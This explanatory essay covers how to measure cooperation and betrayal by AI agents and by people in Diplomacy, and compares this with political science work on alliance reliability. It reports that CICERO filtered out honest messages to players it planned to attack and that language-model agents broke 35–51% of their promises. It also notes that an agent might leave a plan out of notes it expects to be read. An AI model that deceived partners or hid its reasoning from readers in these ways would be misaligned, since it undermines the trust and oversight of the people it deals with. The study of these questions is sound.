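### Why winning doesn't measure cooperation

A strong Diplomacy player is not necessarily a skilled cooperator, even though the game is known for negotiation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's CICERO was both. In each of 24 games, two to four people played and copies of CICERO filled the remaining seats. CICERO won 20 games, well above the 14 or so it would have won if every player had been equally good, given that it held 99 of the 168 seats.

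To find out how much talking contributed, the researchers also ran 180 games between copies of CICERO alone. In each game, three of the seven copies could send one type of message: ordinary language, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. The best type gave a player about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, and the true effect could easily have been zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gave a player 2.8 more centres. CICERO's strength therefore seems to come mainly from choosing good moves.

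The games between copies can't show how much CICERO gained by talking to people, but in games with people it was not especially persuasive. The researchers recorded each person's planned moves before negotiations and compared them with the final orders. When CICERO suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the suggestion came from another person.

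CICERO also appeared to break commitments less often than people did. The researchers' software detected a broken commitment in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are low partly because most messages don't contain a commitment to a particular move. They are also rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it couldn't detect a broken promise of a general alliance.

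CICERO could also be a dangerous neighbour while breaking few promises. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that its messages generally matched its plans, but that it stopped writing to a player it planned to attack. A filter discarded the honest messages to that player because sending them would have been a strategic mistake. If CICERO was still working with a player it had just annoyed, it often apologised on the next turn for not having seen their message in time.

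### Rules that make restraint visible

Standard Diplomacy is a poor place to look for cooperation among all the players, because whatever one player gains towards winning, the others lose. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring to fix this. Each year, players earn a point for every supply centre they hold beyond the number of military units they keep, so a player with five centres and two units earns three points. The game has no winner. It ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

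Players now do well by disarming, but a disarmed player is easy to take centres from. This dilemma was hidden in standard Diplomacy, but here an observer can see it by counting the units that players disband and the centres they take from one another.

The researchers also measured how well the whole group did, using the seventh root of the product of the seven players' average yearly scores. Unlike a total, this measure falls when the points are shared unevenly. With two players, scores of 3 and 3 give √9, or 3, while scores of 5 and 1 give √5, or about 2.2.

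Mukobi and colleagues prove that peaceful disarmament can be an equilibrium in a simplified version of the game with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral centre and later disbands all its units. If anyone attacks, the others rearm and take the attacker's centres. Everyone earns more if they disarm earlier. The plan can fail if they disarm exactly two years before the end, because an attacker can then seize undefended centres and the others don't have enough time to retaliate.

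In experiments with 2023 models, players took far fewer centres from each other than in standard Diplomacy. Groups of GPT-4 agents earned the highest joint scores, mostly by disarming together, though several weaker models did no better than random play.

The researchers then tested whether an attacker could break this peace. They replaced one agent with a program that played peacefully until the others had few units left, then conquered as much as it could, and then disarmed to collect points. One such program was enough to exploit the other agents, which failed to defend themselves and kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had attacked them.

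This shows that attacking a disarmed neighbour was possible and profitable, so the peaceful agents' restraint seems to pass the test. But the attacker chose its conquests using a policy trained specifically to play Diplomacy. Mukobi and colleagues had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, which worked much less well. For those models, a profitable attack may have been legal and visible but beyond their skill, which would make their peacefulness weaker evidence of cooperation than it appears from the board.

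## What an attack after a friendly message shows

Suppose Red offers Blue an alliance on turn 5 and invades on turn 7. The invasion alone doesn't show that Red lied, though Blue will probably think so, because Red may have meant the offer and changed its mind later. Even if Red does this repeatedly, the attacks alone don't show that its offers are worthless, as an observer may conclude, because Red may attack players it hasn't written to even more often.

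The attack-after-message rate is the share of cooperative messages whose sender attacks the recipient within a stated number of turns. Anyone with a game's log can calculate it, but the result depends heavily on the exact definition.

### Defining the rate

For a window of *k* turns, a workable version is:

attack-after-message rate = messages whose sender attacks the recipient within *k* turns ÷ messages whose sender could have attacked the recipient within *k* turns

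Only cooperative messages count. "I won't attack you" is cooperative, but "please don't attack me" isn't, because it offers nothing. "I'll leave you alone if you leave the fort" should count only if Blue leaves the fort.

Repeated messages can distort the rate at which attacks follow messages. If Red writes to Blue ten times before attacking it, and writes to Green once and leaves it alone, an attack followed ten of the eleven messages, or 91%, even though Red attacked only one of the two players. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to play Diplomacy and gave it a small reward for each message it sent while players were planning moves. The model learned to send duplicates. It is safer to count each pair of players at most once per turn, and to also report the share of recipients that the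 sender attacked.

The player at risk may be someone other than the recipient of the message. If Red promises Blue that it will leave Green alone, an observer can test the promise by checking whether Red attacks Green. A public offer of peace to three players is best treated as three offers, because the sender can keep its word to two of them and break it to the third.

A longer window after a message will usually include more attacks, even if the messages are unrelated to the attacks. Suppose Red has a 10% chance of attacking Blue on any turn, whether or not it has sent a message. The chance of at least one attack within *k* turns is 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>, or 10% for one turn, 27% for three and 65% for ten. If an offer names a period, the window should match it. The observer should also leave out messages sent so late that the game ends before the window does.

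An attack is hard to define because players sometimes agree to moves that look hostile. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* counts invading another player's territory as hostile, and also supporting that player's enemy. It ignores cases where two players order units into the same empty province, because allies sometimes do this to keep the province empty. In a game that Duffy and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople from Turkey in return for a ceasefire. Turkey, played by Kimi-K2, agreed. On the next turn Russia took Constantinople and also moved to capture Ankara. Software that counts every entry into another player's territory would record two attacks, although Turkey had agreed to give up Constantinople.

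### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Over many games, Red sends 200 friendly messages, 120 of them to players it could attack within the next three turns. It attacks the recipient in that time after 40 of the messages.

The rate is 20% if we divide by all 200 messages and 33% if we divide by the 120 that Red could have followed with an attack. The higher figure is more useful to Blue, because Red could lower the 20% figure just by writing to more players who are too far away to attack. Shi and colleagues likewise counted only the scenarios that allowed a selfish departure when they calculated how often models made one.

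To judge how well a message predicts whether Red will attack, Blue needs to compare the 33% with how often Red attacks players within reach that it *hasn't* written to. Suppose the logs contain 80 such cases, watched for the same three turns. The table shows two possible results.

| Attacks without a message | Attack rate without a message | Attack rate after a message | Likelihood ratio of a message |
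|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 80 | 50% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 16 of 80 | 20% | 33% | 0.78 |

If Red attacked in 40 of the silent cases, there are 120 peaceful cases in all, and Red sent a friendly message in 80 of them, or 67%. It also sent one before 40 of its 80 attacks, or 50%. Dividing 67% by 50% gives a ratio of 1.33, so a message is weak evidence of peace. If Red attacked in only 16 of the silent cases, the same calculation gives 0.78, and a message is weak evidence of attack, even though Red's record after friendly messages is the same in both rows.

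The comparison can still mislead if Red writes mainly to players it is likely to attack anyway. The next table splits the cases with 16 silent attacks by whether the neighbour was weak or strong.

| | Attacks after a message | Attacks without a message |
|---|---|---|
| Weak neighbours | 38 of 100 (38%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Strong neighbours | 2 of 20 (10%) | 11 of 70 (16%) |
| All neighbours | 40 of 120 (33%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

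Overall, players that received a message were more likely to be attacked than players that did not. But within each group, weak neighbours and strong ones, those that received a message were less likely to be attacked. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because Red sent most of its messages to weak neighbours, which it was also more likely to attack. Blue knows whether it is weak, so it should use the row for its own position. A real analysis would also have to match cases on the stage of the game and on what Red was doing elsewhere, and it would need more than ten cases in which Red sent a weak neighbour no message.

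A matched comparison helps Blue predict an attack, but it doesn't show that writing made Red more peaceful. Red may simply write to the neighbours it already means to spare. Researchers could randomly block some of Red's messages without telling Red beforehand which ones, but this would test the effect of delivering a message rather than of writing one.

### Five explanations for one attack

A rate describes many cases. Blue has only one, and at least five different things could have happened in it.

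| What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Red lied when it made the offer | A private plan to attack that is older than the message |
| Red changed its mind | A peaceful plan when it wrote, then a change on the map, such as Blue's border emptying |
| Red retaliated | An earlier hostile move by Blue, or one that Red believed Blue had made |
| The deal had run out, or the two sides read it differently | The exact terms, and how each side described them at the time |
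| Red blundered | An attack that gained Red nothing and that its plan didn't mention |

What Blue should do next time depends on why Red attacked. If Red tends to change its mind, Blue can keep its border guarded and ask again just before each turn, when Red's answer is more likely to be current. If Red lied, asking again won't help. If the two sides misread the deal, clearer terms may be enough to prevent another attack.

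Meta's researchers used this distinction to defend CICERO, their Diplomacy system. Answering questions online as MetaAI_Official, they wrote that it might change its mind about its moves after talking to a player, but that "it does not intentionally lie". CICERO's broken deals don't refute this, because a sincere player that keeps recalculating its best move will also break deals. But its partners suffered the same losses either way, and a player that drops a deal whenever it finds a better move offers little commitment.

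Private plans are the most direct evidence of intent if the agent writes them at the right moment. In *When Agents Lie*, agents wrote a plan before each announcement, so the researchers could see that most broken announcements had been false from the start. In the study by Duffy and colleagues, models negotiated first, then privately summarized what they had agreed and whether they meant to do it, and then chose their moves. If a model planned a betrayal in its summary, a blunder is unlikely. But because the model wrote the summary after making the promise, researchers can't use it to tell a lie from a quick change of mind.

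The timing of an attack narrows the possibilities further. In another of their games, Kimi-K2 played France and sent Italy an ultimatum in the autumn of 1906, demanding that it pull back two armies. France would then move an army into Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied fully. France invaded three turns later, in the spring of 1908, and Kimi-K2 wrote in its private diary that the army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy".

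The invasion was clearly deliberate, and Italy had done nothing to provoke it. It is less clear that France lied in 1906. The army that the deal had brought into Tuscany led the attack, which suggests a plan, but the diary entry dates from the invasion. France had also promised little beyond its next move and a discussion, so it could have argued that the deal had expired. To settle the question, we would need to know what Kimi-K2 was planning when it wrote the ultimatum.

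Timing is also the main test of whether an attack was retaliation. The observer needs to know who moved first and what Red could see, since Red may have wrongly believed that Blue had attacked. When players move simultaneously, both may attack on the same turn because each expects the other to. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* counts each of these rare cases as two betrayals.

**Replaying the position** is possible with AI agents but not with people. Duffy and colleagues built a tool that restarts a game from a saved position and plays the same phase 30 to 120 times. They used it to test prompts and methods of persuasion, but it would also work for studying betrayals. Suppose Red attacks in 27 of 30 replays after Blue withdraws its troops, but in only 4 of 30 when researchers edit the position to leave Blue's troops in place. The withdrawal then explains most of the attacks. If Red attacks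 in only 1 of 30 replays of the original position, the original attack was probably a fluke.

A replay can't fully separate a lie from a change of mind either. A Red that planned all along to attack if Blue withdrew would produce the same 27 and 4 as one that hadn't thought of attacking until it saw the open border. The researchers could go back to just before the offer and ask copies of Red what they plan to do. They would also need enough replays, because when the true rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 30 replays and 9 with 120.

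### Why written reasoning is imperfect evidence

An agent can act on something it never writes in its private notes. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' games, a probe of the model's internal activations separated deliberately broken promises from accidental ones, while a simple classifier using the words of the model's private reasoning did no better than guessing.

Asking for notes may itself encourage deception, as asking for plans may in *When Agents Lie*. Duffy and colleagues' prompt asked each model to state the moves it had agreed to "and whether you intend to fulfil them". The agent also reads its notes before it moves, so they partly cause its behaviour as well as recording it.

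An agent's notes can be an unreliable guide to its moves and motives. It may write that it will keep a pact and then break it because it misread the map or forgot the terms. It may also give a strategic reason for an order it would have given anyway. An agent that expects someone to read its notes could leave a plan out of them. A plan to betray written before the offer is still strong evidence that the offer was a lie, especially if the later moves match the plan, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the offer was sincere.

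### What the rate leaves out

Red can harm Blue badly without attacking it, perhaps most often by withholding promised help. Duffy and colleagues tracked four kinds of promise, and their published figures imply that 66–79% of the promises each model broke were promises to support a unit or join an attack. An attack-after-message rate would have left out most of these, although Blue can lose as many troops when an ally fails to turn up as it would in an invasion.

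Red can also pass Blue's plans to Green, who then uses them to choose where to attack. An observer can detect this only by comparing Red's messages to Green with what Blue had told Red. Red's support for Green's attack is easier to detect because it appears in Red's orders.

Some players deceive without ever making a false offer. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which tests ways to detect deception in Diplomacy, includes omission as well as outright lies. CICERO stopped writing to players it planned to attack, so those attacks followed silence and wouldn't have raised its rate of attacks after friendly messages. A player like this could have a rate close to zero and still be a dangerous neighbour. Comparing that rate with its rate of attacks after silence would reveal the pattern, because most of its attacks would follow silence.

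The rate doesn't count threats either. Italy pulled back its armies because France threatened to invade, and France would have profited even if it had never attacked.

### Human Diplomacy players

Online versions of Diplomacy record every message and order. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* used 249 online games, with 145,000 messages between players.

It identified friendships from players' actions rather than their messages. Two players were friends if they had supported each other's units at least twice in succession, over at least three turns. The friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, and whoever committed the first was the betrayer. Requiring two hostile acts should exclude many blunders, but it also excludes an ally that attacks once and then makes peace.

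Friendships between players who had helped each other for two turns had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for players who had helped each other for ten turns or more. A long record of actual help is therefore reassuring, but it does not rule out a break. Part of the difference may come from selection, because pairs with the sharpest conflicts of interest tend to fall out early.

The researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game. Future betrayers wrote more positive messages than players in the lasting friendships. One Austrian player answered a German proposal with "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through", and then immediately invaded Germany. Future victims used more words about planning ahead than their betrayers did, perhaps because only the betrayer knew that the partnership would end.

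Blue can't use these results to estimate how often allies betray each other, because half of the message sequences end in betrayal by design, as Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016) explain in notes to the data. A detector that works well on this sample would raise many more false alarms in games where betrayal is rarer.

Orders also can't show what a player meant when writing a message. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov, Benny Cheng and colleagues had Diplomacy players label each message they sent as truthful or a lie, and each message they received as believable or not. If a sender labels a promise truthful and later breaks it, a change of mind or a mistake is more likely than a lie. The labels depend on players being honest with the researchers, but hindsight couldn't affect them because players made them before they knew how the turn would go.

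### Promise tracking with language models

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises each model made as France over eight games. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages and picked out promises, including implicit ones that began with phrases such as "Let's" or "We should". If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy then compared the promise with France's next orders. It counted a promise as broken if France attacked a player it had promised not to attack, supported someone else's attack on that player, or failed to give promised help.

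Mean betrayal rates, the share of promises a model broke, ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The models broke promises of support and joint attack far more often than promises of neutrality. These rates don't measure how often an attack followed a friendly message, and "betrayal" is a strong word for some of the broken promises they count.

Part of the gap between Kimi-K2's and Gemini's rates of broken promises comes from the kinds of promises they made. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to join attacks, a kind of promise every model usually broke, while Gemini's most common promise was to stay neutral. If Gemini had made Kimi-K2's mix of promises and broken each kind at its own usual rate, it would have broken about 40% of them instead of 34%. (The 34% pools all types of promises, so it differs slightly from the published mean of 35.2%.) That would close about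 a third of the gap. The rest comes from how often the two models kept the same kinds of promises, at least as the judge rated them.

The set-up also made some promises harder to keep. The prompt for choosing orders listed the moves a model's own units could make and the support they could give each other, but not the support they could give other players' units, which the model had to work out from the map. The prompt for the private summary also included a warning that the model wouldn't see the full negotiation log when choosing orders, so it could easily miss a promise that the summary left out.

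The standard system prompt also encouraged aggression by telling models to "expand aggressively" and avoid passive moves. O'Neill and colleagues found that an instruction to deceive when necessary greatly increased deception in their game, and an instruction to expand may similarly increase attacks on allies. The betrayal rates therefore describe only how these models behaved under these prompts.

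Checking only the next set of orders reduces the risk of blaming a model for breaking a deal that had already expired. But it would have missed Kimi-K2's invasion of Italy, which came three turns after the deal.

The judges' reliability is uncertain too. To check it, the researchers had GPT-4o label 50 messages at three settings of randomness. The labels agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

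κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.5 with 84% agreement shows only moderate consistency, because chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. More importantly, the test compared GPT-4o with itself. If GPT-4o always mislabels "We should attack Green" as a promise, the test will count those errors as agreement.

Random judging errors would also make the models' betrayal rates look closer together than they are. If a judge misses 10% of betrayals and wrongly reports betrayal in 10% of other cases, a true betrayal rate of 20% appears as 26%, and one of 60% appears as 58%.

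*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) offers a better model for such a check, although its AI judges labelled negotiating tactics, such as compliments and apologies, rather than broken promises. Three experts, all of whom co-wrote the paper, independently labelled 128 messages. The AI judges agreed with the experts more closely than paid crowd workers did, particularly when the AI judges' prompts included instructions and examples. The AI judges did well on apologies and compliments but had more trouble with messages that expressed personal thoughts. An equivalent check for promise tracking would have people who know Diplomacy decide which messages contain promises and which orders break them.

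### Alliances between states

Political scientists have faced the same counting problems for over 40 years in studying military alliances, which courts can seldom enforce. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) reviews estimates of how often states honour these treaties. In 1980, Sabrosky estimated 27% (Storm gives 20% in one footnote), and Siverson and King estimated 23%. Both estimates measured whether states joined their allies' wars.

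Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, raised the estimate to 74.5% by checking what each treaty required. Many alliances apply only to wars against particular countries or in particular regions, and many don't oblige their members to fight at all. When India attacked Pakistan in 1971, for example, the United States belonged to an alliance with Pakistan called SEATO. The American obligation under that treaty covered only communist aggression, so staying out of the war didn't violate it. (A separate agreement between the two countries did apply, as Storm notes.)

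Leeds and colleagues in effect removed cases from the denominator, much as we removed messages to players out of reach. They also counted promises not to attack an ally, which a state can keep by doing nothing. Including these should make the overall record look better than if they had counted only promises of help, as with the language models' promises of neutrality.

Later estimates fall between these extremes. Storm reports that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied a similar method to wars up to 2003 and found that states honoured 50% of their commitments. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimate that states honoured about two thirds of the alliances that wars brought into effect over two centuries.

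| Estimate | Share honoured | Period | What counts as honouring an alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siverson and King | 23% | 1815–1965 | Joining the ally's war |
| Sabrosky | 27% | 1816–1965 | Joining the ally's war |
| Leeds and colleagues | 74.5% | 1816–1945 | Doing what the treaty required in that war |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all types | 50% | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty required in that war |
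| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 41% | 1816–2003 | Fighting alongside the ally |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 67% | Two centuries | Several definitions compared |

The record also seems to have worsened after 1945, so definitions don't explain everything. Storm counts 59 tests of defence pacts in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on. The overall rate of 41.18% corresponds to 42 pacts honoured in 102 tests. Storm also cites a rate of 13.95%, which matches 6 out of 43 and so appears to describe the later period. That would leave 36 out of 59, or 61%, for the earlier period.

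Chiba and colleagues also find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with more than two members. But they attribute the low estimate for the larger alliances to a few closely related cases. One event can be counted as many failures, just as one attack after ten friendly messages can be counted as ten.

Storm argues that the coding also makes recent alliances look worse. A state counts as joining a war only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 troops in battle, so arms shipments and shows of force don't count. The data cover only wars between states, so they leave out NATO's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, the United States had defence commitments to both sides. The data count this as two commitments that the United States failed to honour, although helping either ally would have meant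 fighting the other.

The alliances tested by war also aren't a representative sample. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are reliable, and enemies, who can roughly tell which, attack members of 5% of the reliable alliances and 50% of the unreliable ones. War then tests 4 reliable alliances and 10 unreliable ones, and states honour only 4 of the 14, or 29%, although 80% of all the alliances would have held. Storm's figures suggest this may have become a bigger problem, since war tested 53% of the defence pacts active before 1945 but only 19% of those active afterwards.

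An alliance's reliability also depends on its members' situation. Nieman and Gibler argue that strategic circumstances explain reliability better than democracy or shared values do. This fits the games, where the same player may keep a pact while Green is strong and break it once Green is weak.

To show how much an alliance matters, a fulfilment rate must also be compared with how often otherwise similar states without a treaty join comparable wars. If they join only 2% of them, even Sabrosky's 27% could be strong evidence that an ally will help.
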